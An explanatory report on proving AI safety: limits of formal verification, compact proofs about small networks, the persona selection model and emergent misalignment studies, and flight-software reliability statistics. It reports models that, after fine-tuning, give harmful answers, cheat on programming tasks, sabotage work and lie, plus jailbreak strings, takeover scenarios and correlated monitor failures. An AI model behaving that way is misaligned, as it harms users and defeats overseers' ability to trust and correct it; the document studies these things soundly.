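In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that this gap between the model and the world means the proposal fails against the threats that matter most. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to make sure that bugs in the onboard software would not cause it to fail. They didn't prove anything about the physical landing, or even about short circuits in the computer. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

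Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson concludes that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another critic compares the demand to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

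One reader of Dickson's post replied that he was attacking a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues had made. They wrote of DNA machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, which might need little more than a list of forbidden sequences. That sounds feasible, but the list would protect people only from pathogens whose sequences are already on it, and one reason to worry about advanced AI is that it might design new ones.

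Other defenders point out that people can prove things about a system without simulating it. Because energy is conserved, a physicist can prove a limit on how far a pendulum will swing without calculating any of its swings. Engineers can also design systems to be easy to verify. Both methods help with carts and computer chips, but nobody has found a conserved quantity that ensures a neural network behaves honestly.

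Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the world is too complicated to model, and they have several replies. One is that the certificate can take the model's errors into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is correct, but a strong guarantee requires a very low error rate. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula guarantees only a 37% chance of completing a thousand steps safely. Keeping the risk below the 0.1% threshold from the earlier example over 10,000 steps would require an error rate of about one in ten million. The proof also can't establish ε, so someone has to do that separately.

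They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model accurately. If this were right, the most dangerous systems would be ones that people could model.

A verifier needs a better model of the world than an AI planning a takeover does, because the verifier has to account for everything that might follow from an action before anyone takes it. The AI needs only one plan that works, and it can adjust that plan as it goes along.

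Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so other people can criticise them. But the modellers, like Kelvin, may rely on an assumption they don't know they are making, so the argument may still be unsound even after a computer has checked every line of it.

For a system that talks to people, the specification may be an even bigger problem than the model. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would need a formal definition of harm and a model of what readers do with the advice. If the model allowed for everything a reader might do, the verifier would reject nearly every useful answer. Developers could substitute something easier to measure, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the substitute may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimizes for it.

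### ARIA changes course

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that started in 2024 under Dalrymple at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade people that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposed actions.

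ARIA has since given up much of this. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for writing and checking proofs. In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who had taken over as director, published a new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

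According to the web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and ways of containing AI agents. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

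ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and doesn't concede Dickson's argument. Still, it has moved to software, where his argument is weakest because software already consists of exact symbols and rules. There is good evidence that proofs work for software. In an American military research programme, formally verified software held up against sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that could carry a crew. Verifying large systems has taken far too much human effort, but AI may change that.

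Ammann and Dickson also agree on what will remain difficult. Dickson expected AI to help with finding proofs but not much with modelling and specification. Ammann writes that as proofs become easy to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and part of the programme aims to help people check those. Dickson also raised the question of how an outsider can know that a proof refers to the machine in front of them, and Ammann lists it as an open problem.

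### What people have proved about networks

A gatekeeper can check an action without knowing anything about the network that proposed it, but proving things about the network itself would be far more convenient. People can prove that a particular program is safe, and they can refuse to run any program that lacks such a proof. Some people think mathematics forbids this because of Rice's theorem, which states that no single program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem rules out a universal safety checker, but not proofs about particular programs.

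If a network reads inputs of limited length, someone could in principle check it by trying every input. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of words has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten pieces. A useful proof has to be much shorter than a check of every input, so it has to take advantage of how the network works.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on very small networks. They trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had a single layer and about 8,300 weights. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could run a network on all of them and compare the result with their shorter proofs.

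The researchers first worked out what the networks were doing. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number, then copies whatever it attends to. If the input is one 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention and the 39s share the rest, so the network should answer 40. The researchers used this explanation to write 102 kinds of proof, each guaranteeing a minimum accuracy over all inputs. The table shows three of them, with averages over the 151 networks.

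| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Analyse the network's main parts separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how the parts work | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second method needs about one four-millionth of the computation of the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. This is impressive, but the guarantee covers only average accuracy. An accuracy of 95.3% allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers, and the proof doesn't identify which inputs produce them, so it would be no help if one of those inputs were the AI's first opportunity to seize power.

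Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation is incomplete. The network also contains many small effects that look like noise, and a proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way. Suppose 100 such effects can each shift an output by 0.01 in either direction. If they are independent, they will typically shift it by about 0.1 in total, but a proof has to allow for a shift of 1. In a network with many layers, each layer may also magnify the errors from the one before. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle to using the method.

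Later work has extended the method modestly. Wu and colleagues (2024) applied it to small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. For 45% of the networks, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy with a proof about three times faster than trying every input. Compact proofs may turn out to be most useful for grading explanations of networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them mainly for this purpose, because a more faithful explanation leads to a tighter guarantee.

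Another option is to replace the network with ordinary code that can be proved correct. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated tool that extracts the algorithm from a small network that has learned to add, and rewrites it as code. The researchers then proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers that never came up in training. This works well when there is a short algorithm to extract, but nobody knows whether most of what a language model does can be written as one.

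### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, aims for something weaker than proof. Its researchers want to estimate how a network behaves by reasoning about its weights, assuming that two things are unrelated until someone finds a connection. They call this a heuristic argument.

Suppose a network does something catastrophic only when two internal signals are both on, and each is on for one input in a million. A developer who tests a million inputs will probably never see both on at once. From these facts alone, one can prove only that the catastrophe happens on at most one in a million inputs, because both signals can't be on more often than either one is. A heuristic argument treats the signals as independent and multiplies their probabilities, which gives one in a trillion. If a researcher later discovers that the same kind of input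 turns on both signals, the estimate goes up, possibly to one in a million.

Heuristic arguments avoid the problem that Gross and colleagues ran into, because they don't have to assume that small errors all push in the same direction. But a new discovery can overturn a heuristic argument, which can't happen to a correct proof. Heuristic arguments also seem weakest against deception. If an AI behaves well until it has a chance to take over, its dangerous tendencies are strongly connected, and anyone who hasn't found the connection will badly underestimate the risk. ARC hopes to address this by building the explanation as the network trains, so that whatever creates such a connection also leaves a trace in the explanation.

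In 2025 ARC set itself the more definite target of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would, for the same amount of computing. In January 2026 it published a collection of tiny networks for testing ideas of this kind. The largest has 1,408 weights, while large language models have hundreds of billions. ARC thought it more or less fully understood a network with 32 weights, but after a lot of work it had failed to understand one with 432.

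### Principle or scale?

For the networks, the obstacle seems to be mostly scale. Nothing in mathematics rules out a proof about a particular large network, and AI systems may get very good at finding such proofs. But a short proof may not exist. A network might behave well because of billions of small facts about its weights that don't form any simpler pattern, and then every proof would be too long to be practical, however capable the AI searching for it.

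The obstacle to proving that a system will be safe in the world depends on what people want the proof to do. If they want a guarantee that extends to new conditions, the obstacle is one of principle, because no proof can establish that its own premises are true. If they want low risk in a narrow setting, better models and wider margins will often be enough, as with the cart. A general-purpose AI is harder because it can affect the world in so many ways that nobody knows how to write a cautious model that still lets it do anything useful.

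Proofs could therefore be valuable for the systems around an AI, such as the software that confines it or the power grid it might attack. They would make escape or attack harder, but they would not show what the AI wants. They would not meet the theory-first standard's main demand either, because an AI can persuade a person to open a provably secure door, and predicting whether it will try requires some account of its values.

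## The persona selection model: an empirical account of values put to the test

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, propose an account of this kind in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that an AI assistant is rather like a character in a story, and that people can predict what it will do by working out what the character is like. Marks is the same Sam Marks who argued with Yudkowsky about critical tries. The "model" in the title is a theory, not an AI system, so this report uses the paper's abbreviation, PSM.

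### Many characters, one Assistant

PSM starts from what a network has to learn to predict text. Take a story in which David must decide whether to recommend an ex-colleague for a job he secretly wants himself. To continue it well, a network has to keep track of what David wants and what his ex-colleague doesn't know. Training on trillions of words produces a base model, a network that can imitate a huge range of people, fictional characters and AI systems. Developers then train it further on conversations between a user and an "Assistant", rewarding the answers they like. According to PSM, this later training mostly selects and refines one of the characters the network can already imitate. Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea as their own, since others were writing about it in 2022.

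To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of person would give that answer to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that person. The strictest version of the theory treats training as Bayesian updating. If h is a kind of character, x is the prompt and y is the answer, then

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) × P(h)

Suppose a network starts with 90% of its weight on a competent, kind Assistant, 9% on a careless one and 1% on a malicious one. Developers then train it on code containing security holes that the user didn't ask for. If the competent character never writes such code and the other two write it equally often, the careless character ends up with 90% of the weight and the malicious one with 10%, up from 1%. But if the user had asked for code with a security hole, all three would have written it, and the weights would have stayed the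 same. Marks and colleagues consider this strict version of the reasoning somewhat too strong, but they use the same reasoning less formally.

Some of the evidence for the persona selection model (PSM) is behaviour that developers had no reason to train. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips", a goal that AI systems often have in stories about AI takeover. Other evidence comes from inside networks. The pattern of activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that representations of emotion are just as easy to detect in base models as in finished assistants, which also fits PSM.

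Marks and colleagues also list evidence that complicates their account. AI systems have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 told a user that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Certain strings of near-gibberish make a chatbot help with requests it would normally refuse. None of this looks like a character trait. The researchers suggest that the network is failing to imitate the Assistant, just as an author who thinks water boils at 50°C will write characters who think so too. This is plausible for arithmetic, but the same explanation could cover almost any failed prediction. And if gibberish gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, the instructions are just as dangerous whether or not they reflect the Assistant's character.

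### Training on insecure code

The most important evidence for PSM is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model extra training on 6,000 examples in which the assistant put security holes in code without warning the user. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates as 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected and 6% on 48 that they had registered in advance. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that researchers at Imperial College London later found higher rates when the training examples involved bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports.

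Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). They trained some models on secure code, and others on the same insecure code but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither group became broadly misaligned. The second control is more informative because the assistant wrote the same code as in the original experiment, so the code alone can't have made those models harmful. PSM's simple explanation is that writing insecure code when a user asks for it is no evidence of malice.

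Hardly anyone seems to have expected this result. Betley and colleagues found the effect by chance, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. This was a good way to avoid hindsight bias. The researchers found the real results "highly surprising", especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to a summary quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). By then, people had been describing language models as simulators of characters for about three years, but the idea evidently hadn't led most of those researchers to expect the result.

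In late 2025 Anthropic found a similar effect in training closer to what AI companies actually do. Its researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on those tasks. Models that learned to cheat could also become deceptive and sabotage work, as The Decoder described in *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. This behavior fell substantially when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was allowed, and got worse when they strictly forbade it. PSM can explain both results, since cheating is obedient when it is permitted and defiant when it is forbidden. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. Telling a model during training that cheating is allowed is called inoculation prompting, and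 developers now use it on commercial models.

### Explanations and predictions

Marks and colleagues published PSM after all these results, so it explains them but didn't predict them. One reader of their post argued that PSM could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious. If the fine-tuned model had stayed friendly, supporters of PSM could have said that the model had correctly identified the programmer as careless.

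The Anthropic side replied that the training examples didn't look like ordinary carelessness. In about a sixth of them, the assistant, for no apparent reason, gave everyone permission to change a file. In another, it used a function whose documentation warns in a large red box never to use it on untrusted data. The malicious character should therefore gain at least some weight, and PSM predicted only that harmful answers would become more common.

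This reply convincingly explains the direction of the change but not its size. If the careless character in the example had started with 9.9% of the weight and the malicious one with 0.1%, the malicious character would have ended with 1% instead of 10%. And if malicious programmers leave holes even 1% more often than careless ones, 6,000 examples would raise the malicious character's share to nearly 100%. Nobody knows the real starting weights, so PSM is compatible with almost any rate of harmful answers above the original one.

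Another result is harder to explain away. Researchers trained a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds, and it then claimed that the United States has 38 states. The sceptical reader admitted that a supporter of PSM would have struggled to explain a null result, but this finding was also known before February 2026.

Permission to cheat comes closest to a successful prediction, because the control with insecure code had already given people a reason to expect it to work. But researchers can't yet predict very accurately which wording will work. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog reports a noisy correlation between how strongly a prompt brings out a behaviour and how well it inoculates against it, and warns that the noise may make good prompts hard to choose in advance.

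### Tests since February 2026

Other researchers have since tested some of PSM's less obvious implications. If later training selects a character that the base model already knows, the base model should be able to recognise that character, even when the finished model gives nothing away. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tried this with small models. Amram told a finished model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful, harmless and honest, because the situation gave it no opportunity. The model then answered questions about everyday temptations, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change, and Amram removed any answers that looked suspicious. Next, the base model calculated how likely each remaining answer x was after a description of a secretly harmful assistant, A, and after a neutral description,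 B. The score for each answer was

log P(x | A) − log P(x | B)

Amram summed the scores of batches of 30 answers. When one batch came from the secretly harmful assistant and the other from an ordinary one, the harmful assistant's batch had the higher score 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The finished model did worse than guessing when Amram asked it directly which assistant had written the answers, and GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing.

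This is a striking success for PSM, but it has important limits. An auditor would need to suspect a particular motive before describing it to the base model. The method also failed to distinguish a secret wish to harm from a secret wish for friendship when the models wrote only sequences of numbers. Most importantly, when Amram gave the secretly harmful model opportunities to do harm, it was no more harmful than the ordinary one. The base model had therefore detected traces of an instruction, but there was no evidence that the secretly harmful model would act on it. This limit matters in the case of Bob, the would-be dictator, because the citizens want to know what he will do once he has an army.

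Nadaf tested a different implication, that a model has the internal mechanisms for bad characters before anyone trains it on bad data. In an ordinary finished model, Nadaf found patterns of internal activity that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking those patterns during harmful fine-tuning reduced the rate of broadly harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random patterns made no difference. Adding them to the model without harmful fine-tuning produced harmful answers up to 45.4% of the time. Nadaf also spread a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects, and the harm increased. PSM would suggest this result, since more varied examples should be stronger evidence about a character, whereas the harm should have been diluted if it were only a side effect of learning a narrow task.

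But these experiments used a single model, and blocking the patterns also stopped it from learning the narrow bad behaviour. Giving the insecure code a legitimate purpose, as a control, didn't lower the rate of harmful answers. Models trained on the code without that purpose gave harmful answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the same code for education did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which removing a persona pattern cut harmful answers from about 21% to 10%, so something else must have produced the rest.

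The most worrying results for PSM come from Dubiński and colleagues, who retested the original controls and remedies. They asked the usual questions, then repeated them with a small cue that resembled the training examples.

| Training | Harmful answers to ordinary prompts | Harmful answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, requested for a legitimate purpose (GPT-4.1) | Near zero | 7.1%, when the prompt mentions a class and a legitimate purpose |
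| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversation (GPT-4.1) | Below 2.1% | 31.2%, when the prompt asks for the answer as a piece of Python code |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish (GPT-4o) | Zero | 8.7% on one question, which mentions a fishing trip |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations (GPT-4o) | Near zero | 0.41%, with the same request for Python |

The first row undermines the neatest piece of evidence for PSM. Stating a legitimate purpose was supposed to show that the Assistant meant no harm, but the same kind of statement later triggered harmful behavior in GPT-4.1. (The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.) In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Hitler would, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Some of the resulting models also claimed to be Hitler when told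 never to adopt unexpected characters. Unlike a person, these models seem to have responded largely to the instruction's wording rather than its meaning.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn "conditional personas", different characters that appear in different contexts. This explanation keeps PSM consistent with the result, but it weakens PSM's predictions unless someone can identify beforehand which contexts matter. The example is also a reason for caution about extrapolating. A control seemed to show no problem for a year because researchers asked the questions in one way, and adding a few words changed the result.

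PSM also predicts little about how consistent a character will be. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a model separately on six kinds of harmful data, then asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. After training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, the models chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. After training on insecure code, or on bad security or legal advice, they chose the aligned description every time. Yet when the researchers sampled ten answers to each question, these models gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of the questions. A malicious character might lie about itself, but PSM didn't predict which models would do so.

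Two other studies suggest that character is only part of what changes. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, could raise or lower a model's misalignment by adjusting features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. But training on text about relevant subjects wasn't enough to make a model misaligned. The structure of the answers or their machine-written phrasing also mattered. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) presents evidence that harmful fine-tuning can erode a model's ability to tell characters apart. If so, some misaligned models may have become worse at imitating any character, rather than adopting a harmful one.

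### A character nobody has written

These models are all weaker than the systems that worry advocates of the theory-first standard. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that PSM is roughly true today but argues that it will fail for a superintelligence. If a friendly robot is making coffee and a baby is in the way, its network has been trained on enough text to predict that a kind person wouldn't kick the baby. But that text includes no accounts of a real, kind superintelligence facing choices that no human can understand. Developers would have to build a superintelligence through enormous amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. People don't form their values by doing endless programming and maths problems for rewards, so there is little reason to expect the Assistant's values to develop as a good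 person's would.

One commenter replied that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no examples to follow either. This is true, but it only shows that the problem applies to people too. Another commenter expected the Assistant's motives to carry over, since a system that improves gradually never has to guess how a superintelligence would behave. That seems a good answer to the fear that its values will be more or less random. But the same commenter worried about a character that had secretly resented its work all along and might stop hiding its resentment once it was powerful enough. This is easy to imagine under PSM, because the training text contains many accounts of slaves who revolt and machines that turn on their makers.

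Marks and colleagues also leave open whether PSM will remain as useful if developers use much more reinforcement learning, and they find it plausible that it won't. Networks can learn to pursue goals without imitating anyone, as the programs that taught themselves chess and Go did. Marks and colleagues think that later training has so far mostly drawn out abilities the base model already had, and that reusing a character is the simplest way for a network to do what developers reward. Much heavier reinforcement learning could change both. They write that developers scaled it up substantially in 2025 and that PSM didn't seem to become less useful to them, though they did not measure this.

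They give an example of what could go wrong. Suppose a network can imitate one character who knows about events up to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to lie, or it might learn to switch to the second character whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, no character is lying, but the user is still deceived. A detector that recognises how characters lie could easily miss this.

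### What would satisfy a theory-first critic?

PSM is at least meant to predict values, unlike learning mechanics. To count as the cross-regime theory that Yudkowsky and Soares ask for, it would need to make definite predictions about conditions unlike those it was developed from. The insecure-code experiments suggest a fair test. One team could fine-tune several models on undisclosed mixtures of good and bad examples. A second team, given the training data but not the models, would use PSM to predict how often each model will misbehave and which cues will trigger the misbehavior, and would record its predictions. A third team would do the same using a rival theory. Soares wanted researchers to identify edge cases in advance, and a team that had predicted the figures of 7.1% for GPT-4.1 and 0.3% for GPT-4o would have done that.

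Researchers could test part of the objection about superintelligence before anyone builds one. They could train a small base model on text with every character above a certain level of skill at, say, programming removed, then use reinforcement learning to take the model well past that level. The model would then have no example of a kind person that capable. If people using PSM could repeatedly predict what happened to the model's values, and their predictions didn't get worse with more reinforcement learning, that would be evidence that PSM can still work when a model becomes more capable than any character in its training text, which is the kind of step the objection concerns. Removing the right text would be difficult, but the experiment doesn't require a dangerous system.

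Even a long run of successful predictions would leave two gaps. PSM mostly supports average-case predictions, so it could miss a rare exception, and the last step, to a system able to take over, would still depend on the theory continuing to hold. A dozen good forecasts about small models would make PSM much more credible, but they couldn't justify the 99.8% confidence that the earlier example required. Critics who want guaranteed extrapolation would reject PSM however accurate the forecasts were, while those who want a tested theory could reasonably be persuaded in part. So far, the evidence consists of one promising result about hidden instructions and several failures that nobody predicted.

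## Flight software: how much a record without failures can show

Someone who has given up on predicting an AI's values might still hope to trust it because of its record without failures. Aviation regulators have had to decide how much such a record shows, because airliners depend on software.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners in the United States, calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under its current guidance on aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, each kind of catastrophic failure should have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour. The aim was for all of an aircraft's systems together to cause less than one fatal accident in 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the target assumes 100 kinds of failure could cause such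 an accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total rate. The training firm Sassofia (2024) calls that assumption arbitrary.

The target still allows some accidents. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft might fly 100 million hours in 30 years. Over that time, a kind of failure right at the limit would have about a 10% chance of happening at least once. If all hundred kinds were at the limit, the fleet would have about ten accidents.

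### Three billion hours

Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails by running a lot of valves until they break. Software doesn't wear out. It contains whatever faults its programmers left in it, and it fails when an input happens to reach one. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), treated the arrival of such inputs as random. If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

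e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n

If a program runs for n hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 3/n per hour, because a program with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of running that long without failing. Lowering the limit to 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli give 1.14 million years for one computer because they allowed a one-in-a-billion risk for a whole ten-hour flight and calculated the average wait for a single failure.

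The same problem affects driverless cars. *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that they would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they kill fewer people than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. At the time, Waymo claimed to have driven 20 million miles. Even without any deaths, that distance would only have shown that the rate was below 15 deaths per 100 million miles.

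Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how confident someone should be about the future after seeing a clean record. They began with an observer so ignorant that every failure rate seems equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, high rates have become less plausible, and the probability density for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours is the average of e^(−λt) over that density:

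∫ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. Software that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure, but only about one chance in a thousand of doing so for another million.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that nobody is that ignorant, so they also considered an observer with some faith in the way the software was made. They asked how confident this observer would have to be before testing that the software would survive a million hours, in order to be 50% confident after a thousand hours of testing without a failure. In one of their examples, the observer had to start at 46%, so the test added only four percentage points.

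They applied similar reasoning to methods of writing software. If a method has worked all n times it was tried, and the observer began with no idea how reliable it was, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose someone counts OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as five successes for the method of finding problems and patching them. The formula gives a one in seven chance that the method fails on the next model, even if that model is no different in kind from the previous five.

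Patching also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. In one military-style control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, almost twelve times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A patch can also introduce a new fault, and gaining confidence that it hasn't takes more testing.

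### A million safe episodes

AI developers can run far more tests than aircraft makers because they can run many copies of a model at once. If a developer runs a million test episodes and none ends badly, the 95% upper limit on the rate of bad outcomes is 3 in a million. At that rate, a billion uses of the model would still produce about 3,000 bad outcomes.

For a takeover attempt, making the tests realistic may be harder than running enough of them. In the earlier example, the chance of disaster had to be below 0.1%. If the AI will have a single opportunity to take control, 3,000 trials of that opportunity without a failure would be enough, and a developer might run them in an afternoon. If it will have a million opportunities, the developer needs 3 billion such trials, which would be difficult but perhaps possible. This assumes that the trials resemble a real opportunity, and in a one-try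 problem nobody can safely run trials that do.

Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software. A program's reliability depends on where people use it, and nobody knew how to use tests in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

Even when the environment stays the same, a million tests may provide much weaker evidence than they seem to. Suppose a developer generates the million episodes from 1,000 templates, and all episodes from one template succeed or fail together. The developer then has only 1,000 independent tests, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in a thousand, which allows 3 million failures in a billion uses. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) warns that treating tests as independent can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

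Someone also has to notice the failures. By 2011 computers were cheap enough for engineers to simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) pointed out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that doubts about the test equipment, and about whatever decides that a test has passed, then matter more. If an AI judge misses half of the bad episodes, the limit doubles to 6 in a million.

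### What regulators do instead

The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for a complex system, and lets the manufacturer rely on "development assurance" instead of 3 billion hours of testing. The manufacturer writes down everything the system must do, checks that these requirements are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them. The worse a failure would be, the more rigorous this work has to be. Calculated probabilities supplement the engineers' judgment but don't replace it.

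The FAA also tells designers to assume that any single part can fail, however unlikely that is, and to make sure the failure wouldn't cause a catastrophe. Designers add backups, keep systems separate so that one failure doesn't cause another, and leave safety margins. They can cite the service history of similar equipment if they show that it applies to the new aircraft.

Littlewood and Strigini thought this approach was inadequate for software. By their account, regulators at the time required a very low probability of failure but accepted weaker evidence because nobody could demonstrate a probability that low. Eighteen years later, they still found little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices worked. They also complained that people were using their argument to defend the rules, saying that regulators shouldn't ask for a demonstration nobody can give.

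Backups are less reassuring for software than for hardware. Suppose three teams write versions of the same program and the computer uses the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, because an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others.

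Butler and Finelli add that experiments can't establish independence at the level airliners need. If joint failures happened once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none, and engineers who assumed independence could overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold. A developer who uses one AI model to monitor another similarly assumes that the two will fail independently, although models trained on much the same text may well miss the same errors.

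In the early 1990s, British nuclear regulators' guidelines said that nobody could assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Testers can support a claim of a failure rate that low with 30,000 clean trials, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide any further reliability.

These practices amount to a partial theory. Engineers can say what each part of a program is for and why it ought to work, which nobody can do for most of the weights in a large neural network. But they can't derive a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ from that knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini see careful development as evidence for a different claim, that the program contains no faults.

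### Conservative Bayesian inference

A belief that software may be perfect can be combined with a test record, even by someone who is unsure about almost everything else. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs that they can justify, then assumes the worst that is consistent with them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution. In a simple case, the assessor believes with probability θ that the program never fails, and has no idea what its failure probability x is otherwise. After k successful uses, the chance of m more is

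[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^(k+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^k]

The assessor chooses the x that makes this as small as possible. If x were large, the tests would probably have caught it, and if it were tiny, it would hardly matter, so the worst value lies in between. The table compares the result for θ = 50% with Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an ignorant observer.

| Future use, compared with the clean record | Chance of no failure, starting from ignorance | Chance of no failure, starting from 50% belief in perfection |
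|---|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 91% | At least 97% |
| Equally long | 50% | At least 83% |
| Ten times as long | 9% | At least 60% |
| A thousand times as long | 0.1% | At least 50% |

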